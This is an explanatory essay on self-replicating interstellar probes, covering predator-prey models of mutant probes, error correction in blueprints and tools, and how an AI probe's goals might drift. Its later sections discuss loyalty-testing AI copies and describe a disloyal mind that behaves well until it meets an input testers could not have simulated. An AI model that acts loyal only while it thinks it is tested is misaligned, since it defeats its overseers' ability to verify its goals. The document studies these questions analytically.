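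Chen and colleagues start their example with 300 originals and 300 mutants. At first the originals are shrinking about 150 times as fast as they could grow if left alone, and they disappear almost at once. The mutants keep multiplying, and their population takes only about a third longer to double than the originals' would have. The only other balance point in the equations requires a negative number of originals, so it has no physical meaning. The originals still die out if B is set to zero, so that mutation happens only once.

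So predation hides the probes even less well than in Forgan's model, and the originator's own probes are gone. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly, as new mutants replace the old ones.

The collapse is this fast partly because the βxy term is unrealistic. It lets the rate at which each predator destroys prey rise with the number of prey, without limit. If there were a billion originals and two predators, the predators would destroy originals at a rate of a billion per unit of time and build 200 million new predators from the remains. A probe that lived by mining would produce fewer than two copies over the same period.

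Suppose instead that each predator can eat originals only at a limited rate. Predators grow at a rate of 0.75 from mining alone, while the originals grow at 0.99. Since the model requires five victims for each new predator, each predator would need to eat about 1.2 originals per unit of time to keep pace. Predators that ate less would fall behind while there was still empty territory to fill. Once the galaxy was full, the originals could no longer outgrow their losses, and predators that kept eating would gain on them. This limit would delay the replacement but not prevent it, unless the originals could defend themselves.

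### A self-destruct rule that backfires

Chen and colleagues consider a rule that would disable mutated probes. The designers define "self" as a range of acceptable blueprints. If a newly built probe falls outside that range, a code stops it from gathering material or switches it off. This resembles apoptosis, the programmed death of cells.

They worry that if a probe may gather material only while its self-recognition works, the two behaviours share some machinery, and one mutation could damage both. They compare this to a virus in which the same change affects how easily it spreads and how ill it makes people. A probe that could neither recognise its family nor mine could live only by eating originals. In the equations, A becomes zero, and the old cycle of predators and prey returns.

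Chen and colleagues conclude that designers should leave the rule out and keep mining and self-recognition separate. A predator that arose by chance would then probably be able to mine too. It would replace the originals and keep multiplying, which the researchers say is what the designers want.

Only a designer who cares about the number of probes, and not about what they pursue, would want that. A machine trying to preserve its goals should rank the outcomes in the opposite order, because predators that depend on originals cannot outlast them, which leaves some chance that faithful probes survive. One example in the paper combines A = 0 with a very high death rate for the predators, as if the self-destruct code half worked. The populations settle at about 47,600 originals and two predators. More generally, the originals survive whenever γ is larger than A, that is, when mutants break down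 faster than they can replace themselves by mining, so a self-destruct code would not have to be perfect to save the originals.

The warning still applies to the design in which a probe checks its own identity before it eats. It does not apply to Tipler's stillbirth restriction, in which the parent does the checking. If a mutation broke the offspring's self-recognition, the parent's checksum would still catch the mutation.

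Avoiding cannibalism also conflicts with policing drift. Probes that accept a wide range of variants as family are less likely to eat each other by mistake, but they will also leave a drifted lineage alone. Watchers need a narrow definition of family to find rivals, and the narrower it is, the more often a harmless copying error will make faithful probes attack each other.

### What replacement would cost an originator

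Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites the 2022 model of Chen and colleagues to support his view that mutation would not rid the galaxy of probes. He argues that predators and prey would oscillate with a period of 2π times the square root of the product of their characteristic replication times. Forgan's values give a period of about 8 million years. If the originals doubled every three years, as in earlier examples, and the predators lasted a thousand years, the period would be only about 400 years. Ellery is right that some probes remain, but in the 2022 model the populations do not oscillate and the survivors are all mutants.

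This loss is far greater than the earlier estimates allowed for. An error rate of one in a billion would be expected to produce about 100 faulty probes. If even one of them is a self-sufficient predator that the originals cannot resist, it can eventually take everything. Nobody knows what share of faults would produce such a predator. If it were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one among the 100 would be about 10 per cent.

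An ambitious machine with no alternative would still launch at those odds, as long as the predators did nothing it hated. But if it could make copying safe by waiting a million years, it should wait, because a 10 per cent risk is far above the threshold of one in 10,000 found earlier. A machine that mainly wants to survive at home has more to fear, because its own hardware is also refined metal, and a mutant that mines its ancestors would have no obvious reason to spare it. The risk of predators may therefore be a reason for such a machine to stay at home.

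All this depends on whether predators can take a defended system, and neither model includes defence. Hanson assumed that defenders usually win. They would often have time to prepare, because warnings travel faster than probes. If a predator leaves for a system 100 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, a radio message sent at the same time arrives 900 years before it. If the defenders' machines doubled in number every three years, they could build as many in that time as their ore and energy allowed. Defence is hardest in the system where the predator first appears, since its neighbours have no warning and share its design.

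The two models also leave out different things.

| | Forgan | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probes are | 500 linked stars | All in one place |
| What predators live on | Other probes only | Other probes and mined material |
| New predators from mutation | None; both kinds start together | A steady 1% of originals per unit of time |
| Limit on the originals' numbers | 20,000 per star | None |
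| What happens to the originals | About 1,000 survive per star | They die out |

Nobody has yet combined these models by putting mining predators on a map of stars. The 2022 model keeps all its probes in one place, so a new predator can reach every original immediately. On a map, it would have to travel, and by Wiley's argument the originals near the frontier would be safe until the galaxy was full. Filling it might take a million years at a tenth of the speed of light, which is a short delay if the predators can win every system they attack. Forgan's map is also coarse. Ellery estimates that the galaxy's habitable ring has about 12 billion stars, so each of Forgan's 500 represents more than 20 million, and his stars are typically thousands of light years apart.

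Spatial structure also matters for the fragmentation hypothesis. If a model puts all the probes in one place, each winning mutant replaces its predecessor, so the galaxy would have a series of owners, with at most about two at once. If the probes are spread over space, different mutants could win in different regions. Forgan describes a 1996 study by Frachebourg and colleagues of species that eat one another along a line of sites. The species formed alternating blocks that grew steadily, but with more than five species the blocks could freeze in place. A line of sites is very different from a galaxy, but the result suggests that predation among many lineages could produce lasting territories, as the hostile probes in "Hunters in the dark" also did.

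Neither model includes intelligence. Their probes meet at random and never learn, hide, retreat or change their designs. Chen and colleagues mention that builders might prepare their probes to evade or fight enemies, and that probes of different origins might make contact and cooperate. Intelligence would help the original probes recognise a cannibal, but the cannibal would be just as intelligent.

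Neither model includes the probes' goals. Chen and colleagues define a predator by what it eats. Its self-recognition has failed, but the rest of its blueprint could be intact. Such a lineage might replace every original probe and still explore the galaxy, guard it or fill it with whatever the first machine wanted. The originator would then have lost only the probes that were eaten, although success at eating other probes would not keep those goals intact through later replacements. A lineage whose goals had drifted but which never attacked another probe would count as original in both models.

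## Whether copying can be made accurate enough (2013 to 2026)

The error rates used so far, one copy in a thousand and one in a billion, were illustrations and did not come from engineering.

Whether copying errors must eventually make self-replicating probes dangerous depends on how accurately a probe can copy both its blueprint and its tools, which are separate engineering problems. According to the blog article *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), coding theory and stored redundancy deal with errors in information, while errors in physical parts call for measurement, feedback and testing. Popular accounts tend to assume that errors will build up regardless. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), for example, imagines harmless scouts whose programming picks up errors over aeons until some of them produce destructive offspring.

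### Copying the blueprint

A blueprint is a string of bits, so a probe can keep several copies and compare them. Where the copies differ, the probe takes the value most of them hold and corrects the rest. An error, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, survives only if the same bit flips in most of the copies between comparisons.

If the blueprint has 10¹⁸ bits (about 125 million gigabytes) and each bit has a one in 10 billion chance of flipping between comparisons, every copy picks up about 100 million errors each time. With three copies, the majority gets a particular bit wrong with probability 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁰, because there are three pairs of copies that could both be wrong. Over 10¹⁸ bits, that gives a 3 per cent chance of at least one uncorrected error per comparison, which is far too high, but each extra pair of copies divides the risk by about 3 billion.

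| Copies kept | Flips needed to outvote the correct value | Chance that a comparison leaves an error anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 3 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 7 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 9 | 5 | 10⁻³⁰ |

If 100 billion probes each made one comparison a year for 10 billion years, they would make 10²¹ comparisons. With nine copies, the chance of one or more uncorrected errors in all of them is about one in a billion. The calculation assumes the flips are independent, so it holds only if each probe keeps its copies far enough apart that one burst of radiation or one failed memory unit could not damage most of them.

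Error-correcting codes do the same job with less storage. A commenter in *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of encoding a message at twice its length, so that a computer can rebuild it unless more than half is corrupt. That limit applies if the computer knows which pieces are corrupt, but it falls to about a quarter if the computer has to find them itself. The commenter expects that enough error correction would let robots copy themselves without error until the end of the universe, with little overhead.

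Checksums can detect errors made during copying. A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷, so a randomly corrupted blueprint has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching the correct checksum. Even if all 100 billion copies needed to fill the galaxy were corrupted, the chance that any of them would pass is about 10⁻⁶⁶. Replacing every probe a thousand times would raise that chance only to about 10⁻⁶³.

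Designers can also make the remaining copying errors unlikely to produce a working variant. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, cites a test from Yudkowsky, which is whether anyone has audited the design to check that no probable small mutation leads to a different working machine. Encryption is one way to pass this test. If a probe has to decrypt its blueprint before using it, a suitable cipher can ensure that one altered bit turns a whole block of instructions into noise. That would remove most of the small, viable changes a rival would need to evolve.

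Engineers working on real replicators rely on the same tools. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To evolve or not to evolve*, based their safety plan for self-replicating machines on the Moon on error-correcting codes and two kill switches that cut off supplies. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery relies on the codes alone for probes, which find their own supplies far from anyone who could cut them off.

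### Where the checking can fail

A figure like 10⁻⁶⁶ for a checksum holds only if the machine comparing the checksums works. That checker can jam so that it passes every copy. Suppose one copy in a thousand is corrupted and one checker in a million has jammed. Then one copy in a billion is both corrupted and approved, which is about 100 in the whole galaxy. A longer checksum would make no difference, because the risk from the checker is so much greater than the risk from the checksum.

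If a second, independent checker also had to approve each copy, the error rate would fall to one in 10¹⁵, or about one chance in 10,000 of even one bad copy in the galaxy. This requires the two checkers to fail for unrelated reasons. Parent and offspring use the same design, so a fault that makes one miss a bad copy may make the other miss it too. Giving them checkers that work in different ways would be safer.

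The worst error would be one in the part of the blueprint that describes the checker. Every later probe in that lineage would then copy without protection, and the error rate would return to one in a thousand. Replication would not eliminate the lineage, because it would build probes as well as its relatives did, and slightly faster without the checks. Other probes could still detect the error by comparing blueprints when they met.

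Accurate copying also preserves any flaw in the original design. A counter might overflow at the ten-thousandth generation, or the designers might have described a goal in words that make no sense around some unusual kind of star. Every probe would carry the same flaw, so all the lineages would tend to go wrong in the same way. That is bad for the originator but is weak support for the fragmentation hypothesis. Error correction can make random changes to the blueprint about as rare as the designers want, but, like Tipler's restriction, it would not stop a probe from rewriting its own goals.

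### Tools that make worse tools

None of this protects the tools. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2015), Kowald stresses that his error catastrophe can happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computers.

Kowald begins with how cells make proteins. The ribosomes that build a cell's proteins contain proteins themselves, so each generation of ribosomes builds the next. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until protein production collapses. Above the threshold, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a stable level. Kowald argues that a probe's drills, lathes and assembly robots face the same problem.

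Kowald says that too little is known about self-replicating machines for a realistic model, so he offers a toy one. Let S(n) be how well a probe of generation n works, with 1 for a perfect probe, and T(n) the time it needs to replicate:

S(n) = qⁿ

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d)

- q is the share of function that survives each round of copying. Kowald sets it to 0.95, a loss of 5 per cent.
- S_d is the level at which a probe can no longer build anything. He sets it to 0.1.
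- k controls the overall speed. He sets it to 425, which makes the first replication take 500 years.

By the 10th generation, S has fallen to 0.60 and making a copy takes about 850 years. By the 40th generation, S is 0.13 and making a copy takes about 15,000 years. At the 45th, S drops below 0.1 and copying stops.

Kowald assumes that stars are 5 light years apart and that the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. They never quite reach 225 light years, which undamaged probes would reach in 45,000 years. A sphere of that radius holds between 100,000 and 200,000 stars, or one or two in every million in the galaxy.

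To cross the whole galaxy, a lineage would have to lose far less than 5 per cent at each step. This limit comes from setting qⁿ equal to 0.1. The last column of the table applies a stricter standard, under which the final copy takes at most twice as long as a perfect probe's would.

| Hop length | Generations | Largest loss per generation before copying stops | Largest loss if copying time may only double |
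|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.06% |
| 20 light years | 5,000 | 0.046% | 0.012% |
| 5 light years | 20,000 | 0.012% | 0.003% |

So a 20,000-generation lineage can lose at most about 0.01 per cent per generation, less than 1/400 of the loss Kowald assumed. If such a long lineage were the only way to cross the galaxy, this limit would be very hard to meet, because nobody knows how to build a whole industrial base that reproduces itself to one part in 10,000.

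### Putting the tools right

Kowald's formula predicts collapse for every q below 1 because each generation inherits all of its ancestors' losses, repairs none of them, and adds a new one. Suppose instead that each generation adds a 5 per cent loss but corrects a tenth of the loss it inherited, measured on a logarithmic scale so that losses add up. The accumulated loss then levels off at ten generations' worth, where the tenth corrected equals the loss added. S settles at 0.60, copies take about 850 years each, and the lineage can go on indefinitely.

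Collapse requires 45 generations' worth of loss, so to avoid it the probes would only have to correct slightly more than one forty-fifth of the loss they inherit, about 2.3 per cent. Biologists found the same division between runaway and stable error in ribosomes. Whether inherited faults are corrected at all matters much more to the outcome than the size of new errors.

An intact blueprint is not enough for a probe to rebuild its tools accurately, because the probe also needs an accurate standard of length. If the blueprint calls for a shaft 10 millimetres wide, and the probe measures it with a ruler copied from its parent's stretched ruler, the shaft will be the wrong width. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes this as heritable information that bypasses the manufacturing instructions.

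The probe can keep its measurements from drifting by checking them against something that does not wear out. Atoms of a given element emit light of the same wavelengths around every star, and people already define the metre using light and an atomic clock. Some kinds of accuracy need no outside standard. A machinist can make three flat metal plates from three rough ones by grinding them against each other in alternating pairs. Throughout the history of engineering, people have used tools to make better ones.

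Ellery made a similar reply to Kowald in 2025. He expects layered error-detecting and error-correcting codes to protect the blueprint, and precision measurement and calibration to keep manufacturing sound from one generation to the next. He notes that the 450-tonne factory Robert Freitas designed for a probe in 1980 already included repair "wardens" and machines to test the results. Kowald took his 500-year replication time from the same design.

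Variation between copies would also help. Kowald gives every probe in a generation the same loss, but some would presumably come out better than others. If each parent builds m offspring and a fraction f of them work as well as the parent, the number of undamaged probes is multiplied by m × f each generation. That number grows whenever m × f is above 1, so with ten offspring per parent, one good copy in five is more than enough. The damaged probes copy themselves slowly and fall behind.

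Ashworth's *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (2022) challenged the claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations, and concluded that they could spread freely through the galaxy given favourable initial conditions. Ellery cites him for the condition that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Selection for replication would keep equipment such as drills working, but it would not preserve the probes' goals.

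### Who would pay for accuracy

Kowald accepts most of this and agrees that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids the error catastrophe, as cells do. But he claims that nobody would want to build one.

Kowald expects self-replicating probes to grow out of asteroid mining. Once machines can build telescopes and power stations on site, they need little more than extra blueprints to copy themselves. The copies would be useful for science and early warning, but mostly in nearby systems. Distant systems pose less of a threat, add less to what the builders already know, and take thousands of years to reach. Long-lived animals such as elephants and whales reach 100 to 200 years, and Kowald estimates that even beings who had abolished ageing would die of accidents and disease after about 1,000 years on average, so they would have no use for a probe that can replicate for ever.

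Builders would also have a reason to avoid making a probe that copies itself accurately enough. If manufacturing is very sloppy, the probe never finishes a working copy. Very careful manufacturing is slow too, because it rejects more parts and needs more inspection equipment, which the probe must also build. The probe that copies itself fastest has an accuracy between these extremes, and Kowald argues that this accuracy would be too low to avoid the error catastrophe. Impatient builders would choose a design near the fastest one.

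The strength of Kowald's argument depends on how much accuracy slows copying, and he gives no figure. A lineage that follows his formula would at first outpace one that never deteriorates but takes 10 per cent longer over each copy, 550 years instead of 500. The accurate lineage would be ahead by the fifth copy, about 5,250 years after launch and 25 light years out. If accuracy doubled the building time, the accurate lineage would go ahead at the 22nd copy, after 33,000 years and 110 light years. Kowald's argument holds in both cases for builders who live 1,000 years and care about nothing later, because they would choose the less accurate probe, but builders who planned 10,000 years ahead would accept the 10 per cent delay.

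Kowald presents finite lifespans as an assumption that holds for all civilisations everywhere, but he defends it only for biological ones. An AI can move to new hardware indefinitely, so it has no natural lifespan to limit how far ahead it plans. His other assumption, that resources are finite, does apply to an AI, which must still decide how much of them to use on accuracy. For an AI that wants the whole galaxy, the choice is easy. Taking an extra 50 years on each of 20,000 successive copies adds a million years to a 20-million-year expansion, but lets it reach 100 billion systems instead of fewer than 200,000. An AI whose goals put little weight on the distant future, however, would have the same reason as Kowald's builders to accept less accurate copying.

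### Launching everything from home

An originator can also reduce the number of generations. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg, the Oxford researchers who modelled the hidden hunters, propose sending probes from a single solar system directly to every galaxy within reach. The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* explains that each probe, on arrival, copies itself and sends a copy to every star in its new galaxy. Every probe around a star is then only two launches from the original solar system, however far away it is.

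Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme depends on dismantling Mercury, which they calculate would take 31 years, and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. They assume the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and fixed launchers turn half of that power into motion. Because the launchers stay behind, the probes need to carry fuel only for braking. About six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising the reachable universe. Dust is the main hazard in flight, but at 50 or 80 per cent of the speed of light, sending two probes to each target would be enough to make sure one survived.

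The same method would work within one galaxy. Suppose an originator launched a 500-tonne probe, one of the sizes that Armstrong and Sandberg considered, at a tenth of the speed of light towards each of 100 billion stars. The probes' kinetic energy would total about 2 × 10³¹ joules. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, supplying it would take roughly four days of the Sun's output. Fuel for braking would multiply the mass and the energy several times, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only a little over a year of output.

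This makes both kinds of copying much easier. If one copy in a thousand goes wrong, a probe has a 99.8 per cent chance of carrying the original blueprint after two generations, but only a 0.7 per cent chance after 5,000. With Kowald's 5 per cent loss per generation, a two-generation probe would still work at 90 per cent. For a single-stage launch, factories at home would build every probe, and the originator could inspect each one and recalibrate every tool before launch.

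The total number of copies stays the same, so a few of the 100 billion would still leave home with undetected faults. An originator that wants to use a star system, rather than just visit it, also needs a lot of machinery there. If each probe turned an asteroid belt into copies of itself, every system would end up with around 10¹⁶ machines, far more than the number needed to visit every star. But those machines would be within reach of each other, so accurate copies could find and stop a faulty one, which is impossible between stars.

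Direct launches also mean longer flights. A probe that crosses 100,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light has to survive for a million years with no fresh materials, whereas one that stops every 100 light years can rebuild itself every thousand years. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that interstellar space contains much more matter than the space between galaxies, and that direct launches from our Sun might not be possible. An originator therefore has to weigh the damage done by copying against the damage done during longer flights.

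### Ore, furnaces and chips

The harshest criticism in 2026 came from a metallurgist, and it concerned the step that most probe designs cover in a phrase, where the machine gathers local material and builds a copy. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, describes four obstacles:

- Ore has to be concentrated before anyone can use it. On Earth this relies on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid does not supply.
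- Extracting metal takes furnaces, and a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining that comes out of another furnace.
- A probe must make all of its own parts. The NASA study of 1980 assumed that a system could make 90 to 96 per cent of them and would get the rest from home as "vitamins". The missing few per cent include the hardest items, such as computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation.
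- Materials age. Engineers have about 50 years of experience with machines in deep space, mostly from the Voyager probes, and a voyage could take tens of thousands.

Readers answered some of these within days. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko accepted that carbon is common in asteroids and comets, and that a probe could melt nickel-iron without a crucible by levitating it in a magnetic field. He still thought a probe would need furnaces, because extracting metal from oxides requires a hot, sealed container. A reader from the industry thought the furnace problem might take a decade or two to solve, and Marinko called that fair. They agreed that chips were the hardest problem. Ellery is more hopeful. His group has 3D-printed electric motors and, he says, has found a way to print the circuits of a neural network from similar materials, though these are still short of a factory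 that can make all its own parts.

Nobody knows whether a civilisation or an AI could become advanced enough to solve these problems, as one reader of *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* pointed out. But this also means nobody can rule it out. Marinko himself says that physics does not forbid self-replicating probes, and he has begun a study called Project Hephaistos to find out, one component at a time, what a probe could not make.

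The supply of vitamins, the parts a probe cannot make itself, sets a hard limit on copying. If Freitas's 450-tonne factory could make 95 per cent of itself, each copy would need 22.5 tonnes of parts from home. A ship that carried another 450 tonnes of these parts could make 20 copies. Marinko says this limits the number of generations, but strictly it limits the number of copies. If every probe copied itself once per round and all drew on the original stock, the first four rounds would use 15 sets of parts and the stock would run out during the fifth. Making 100 billion copies would take over 2 trillion tonnes of the most difficult parts to make, all from home.

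### Broken probes and rivals

A shortage of chips, like worn-out tools, ends a lineage without turning it into a rival. Kowald even assumes that probes will never change their minds or question their mission. Shortages and worn-out tools reduce the gain from launching, G, and add almost nothing to the loss, L. An ambitious originator whose probes failed after 225 light years would still have gained more than 100,000 systems, so it would have no reason to stay at home.

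A breakdown in the machinery could become dangerous in two ways. The checker that guards the blueprint runs on chips, which are the parts a struggling lineage would make worst. If its checkers failed before its factories did, the lineage could go on building probes for a while with nothing to catch copying errors. Scarcity could also set faithful probes against each other, since a probe that needs chips it cannot make would have even more reason for the cannibalism that the Nadjs feared. Two lineages with identical goals might fight over the last chips unless those goals required them to share.

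Marinko's exchange with his readers also shows why an originator might be tempted to give up accuracy altogether. Several readers pointed out that life replicates well without bearings or furnaces. He replied that life does so by tolerating errors, discarding most of its offspring and taking billions of years, while a probe has to build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades. Designers who relaxed those requirements would have seeded a biosphere and, in his words, "lost the ability to say what it will become". An originator that could not make precise probes might still be able to make living ones. It would then have descendants that rarely break down for good and that evolve by design, which is a much stronger reason not to expand than mechanical wear.

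## Goals that change without any copying error (2022 to 2026)

Suppose engineers solve both copying problems, so that every probe carries the original blueprint and has tools as accurate as the first probe's. The probe still has to find ore, repair itself and make decisions in places its makers never saw. Any of this can change what it pursues:

- It learns from its surroundings. A probe beside a star that throws off violent flares will pick up different habits from one in a quiet system full of ice.
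- It revises its concepts. Most goals rely on words such as "life" or "harm", and a better theory of biology can change what "life" covers.
- It meets cases that its goal does not settle. It has to decide them somehow, and it will probably decide later cases the same way.
- It improves itself. Salib's worry about successors applies to any probe that trains a better version of its own mind.
- Somebody persuades it. This could be another lineage, or a copy of the probe that has thought of a new argument.

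### Two probes and one instruction

In a hypothetical case, two identical probes, A and B, are at stars 20 light years apart. Both carry the instruction "build observatories, but leave living worlds alone". In A's system, an icy moon has an ocean where films of molecules copy themselves imperfectly, and the films that copy best crowd out the others. A studies them for thousands of years and concludes that anything that copies itself and passes on its changes is alive.

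B spends the same period mining asteroids. The machines in its factory copy themselves and occasionally pass on a fault, so B has to consider whether they are alive. If they were, B would have to leave its own factory alone, so it decides that a living thing must be able to feel harm. The two probes send each other reports on minerals and fuel, but neither has thought to tell the other what it means by "alive".

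In year 10,000, B starts mining a moon and finds films like those in A's system. The films feel nothing, so B carries on and mentions them in its next report. The report takes 20 years to reach A, and A's objection takes another 20 to come back. If B's mining machines double in number every three years, one machine will have become more than 8,000 when the objection arrives.

The two blueprints still match, and each probe has obeyed its instruction as it understands it. The originator never decided whether such films count as living, so it is unclear which probe has drifted, if either has. Even with no fault in either machine, they could still become enemies if A thinks its instruction means protecting living worlds from others.

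### Asking the original mind

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues in detail that machines could avoid such drift. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the report and first circulated it in 2022. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution staffed by such AI could pursue almost any goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Lock-in, as they use the term, happens when some important feature of the long-term future, such as whose values prevail, stops being very uncertain.

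They start from the claim that a mind can preserve a goal better than a text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created, but an institution could store a digital mind and consult it. The mind might be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that had talked through many borderline cases with the institution's founders. Error correction would keep the stored file intact.

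The report acknowledges that this does not solve the problem of probes like A and B. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it does not prevent changes that result from running them correctly. An AI that works in the world has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with its habits of thought, as people's goals seem to be, something it learns may change its goals.

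Forethought therefore suggests keeping important decisions away from minds that have learned a lot. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment. This copy has had no earlier chance to drift, but the briefing might sway it. So the institution starts many copies, gives them the facts in different orders, and lets them discuss the answer.

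Three signs can suggest that new information has corrupted a mind's goals rather than informed them. The mind may now want something that plainly contradicts what the original said. A less informed copy, given an accurate summary of the new thinking, may be sure that this thinking breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. The mind's conclusion may also depend on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. Both A and B seem to show this last sign. B might have accepted A's definition of life if it had encountered the films before it had to think about its factory.

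A fresh copy knows too little for most ordinary work, so experienced minds would do that work while less experienced ones supervised them. A researcher that had spent years on a design would need the approval of copies that had spent much less time on it. The institution would also often reset its workers to a state it had tested, and let several of them vote so that a random change in one did not matter.

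The institution would test loyalty by putting copies of a mind through simulated crises. The testers would usually be at least as capable as the mind they were testing, so they could spot any clue that gave the test away. Some situations are hard to fake, though. A disloyal mind could behave well until someone showed it the prime factors of an enormous number, which the testers couldn't find but the mind could easily check. A probe will also have many long periods of experience, which take a lot of computation to simulate. Forethought suggests supervising a mind whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested, and examining its internal computations for signs of its real goals. If copies still disagreed about a case, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its minds away from whatever had caused the disagreement.

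The three writers are not equally confident about every part of this.

| Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution can store complex goals without loss | "Solid" |
| A dominant institution can survive disasters and opponents, except aliens | "Solid" |
| Its AI systems can have the right goals and keep them | Somewhat less certain, because no argument rules out every source of drift |
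| It could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to | More likely than not |
| It could last for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| It could last for trillions of years, if it met no aliens | More likely than not, and at least 20 per cent on a cautious reading |

They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth because an institution there could stop changing. A lineage that keeps arriving at new stars can't do this so easily. "More likely than not" also describes the chance that a method exists, rather than p, the chance that a launch creates a harmful rival. An originator ready to launch would presumably know much better than we do whether the method worked.

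### Waiting for an answer from home

Forethought would prefer a central source to interpret an institution's goals, and everyone else to check that they intend to follow its interpretation. If different parts keep their own versions of the goals, they are more likely to acquire slightly different values, and conflict between them might do more damage than the differences themselves. Forethought adds that the speed of light limits centralisation.

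That distance depends on how long a generation of probes lasts. In the 2012 scheme described earlier, with hops of 100 light years at one per cent of the speed of light, a generation takes 11,000 years. A probe 1,000 light years from home can ask a question and get the answer in 2,000 years, well within one generation. At 50,000 light years, the answer takes 100,000 years, or about nine generations. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, a generation takes 2,000 years and the same answer takes 50 generations.

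A late correction can still help a probe that has misread its instructions and wants to get them right. It is unlikely to help a probe whose goals have already changed, for the reason Salib gave about restoring backups. Obeying messages from home is also risky, because somebody might forge them or the originator's goals might have drifted. Digital signatures could guard against forgery, but they would not reveal a change in the originator's goals.

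Every probe can instead carry the reference mind, which adds almost no mass. Forethought suggests that separated civilisations could carry the same preserved procedure for settling their differences if they later met. Probes A and B could use such a procedure without meeting. Each would send the other everything it knew about the films. Once both files had arrived, each probe would run the same stored mind on the same combined file and get the same answer, so they would have nothing to negotiate. If nobody were allowed to touch a disputed moon until the answer came, B would lose a few decades of mining.

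This works only if both probes send honest files and still care about the answer. The stored mind also becomes harder to use as it gets older. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital minds could preserve values without error, but points out that restarting one would bring back old goals that no longer fit the world. The group sees this as an advantage because it wants ways to end a bad regime, but for a probe it is a drawback. After a million years, a reference mind would need an enormous briefing, and the more it learned, the less it would differ from the experienced mind it was meant to judge.

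### What stability costs

Finnveden estimated that an institution could keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years if it stored every bit five times and kept the whole collection at five sites, which would take 25 times the space. A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked whether a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for redundancy would lose out to one that didn't. Finnveden answered that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of decision-makers, would need so much protection.

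He also suggested that random errors might be more likely to split a civilisation into squabbling factions, which a united enemy could easily conquer, than to corrupt its values slowly. If so, selection would favour lineages that guarded against fragmentation, but only where lineages fight each other. In Hanson's race for empty systems, a lineage that split into factions would lose nothing as long as each faction kept moving.

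The larger drawback is lost learning and growth. The most cautious institution that Forethought describes would prevent any reasoning that might unsettle its values. At the extreme, it would also halt technological progress, which might leave it stuck on Earth when the planet became uninhabitable. Probes would already have left home, so they could keep using the same engines indefinitely, but a lineage that kept improving its engines would overtake them.

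Reviews by reference minds need not slow a probe down much, since they can question it about its last stop during its 10,000 years of flight. But if the reviews delayed the next launch, adding 100 years to each 11,000-year generation, a lineage that skipped them would spread 0.9 per cent faster, enough to win about a fifth of the galaxy's rim if it appeared early.

Finnveden considered whether a power that already dominated everything would accept some risk of drift in return for, say, ten times as much usable storage. He thought that one with limited wants would have enough resources to be cautious. One with unlimited wants would care a great deal about keeping its goals as it expanded, because most resources lie far away in space. He accepted that an impatient one might not bother. An impatient originator might therefore launch early and also put little effort into preventing drift, which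 would make fragmentation more likely.

Another reader asked why such an elaborate system would be needed. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, the reader argued, learning could not alter them, and protecting the file would be enough. Finnveden agreed that this would make most of his discussion of drift unnecessary, and said he had mostly been imagining minds without that separation.

Separating goals from the rest of a mind helps less than this exchange implies. A and B both kept their instruction word for word, but they disagreed because the rest of each mind had to work out what counted as "living". Forethought recognises this difficulty too, since most goals depend on concepts that an AI may revise. A goal about something easy to measure, such as the mass of refined iron, leaves much less room for disagreement than a goal about life.

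### Errors above the level of bits

Some critics think that no system of checks can keep a machine's goals fixed for ever. The essay *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that machinery affects its surroundings in more ways than any built-in control system can track. Some of those effects happen to help the machinery survive or multiply, and no internal check can correct all of these feedback loops. The essay concludes that the machinery therefore changes over time towards whatever keeps it in existence, and predicts that the conditions that sustain it will kill humans. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asks whether evolutionary pressure would gradually push even a superhuman AI that began by doing what people wanted towards expanding itself.

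Supporters of the argument add that error correction works at one level at a time. A code that repairs bits can't fix a badly designed circuit, and a check on circuits can't fix a plan that fails only in the outside world. Monitoring each part requires more parts, which have side effects of their own. Checking also takes time, and a side effect may spread before anyone corrects it.

They are right about the levels, which is why matching blueprints gave us no information about A and B. The conclusion that control must fail is harder to defend. One reply is that a capable AI with the right goals would foresee the danger and design against it. Supporters of the conclusion object that this reply assumes the control they believe is impossible.

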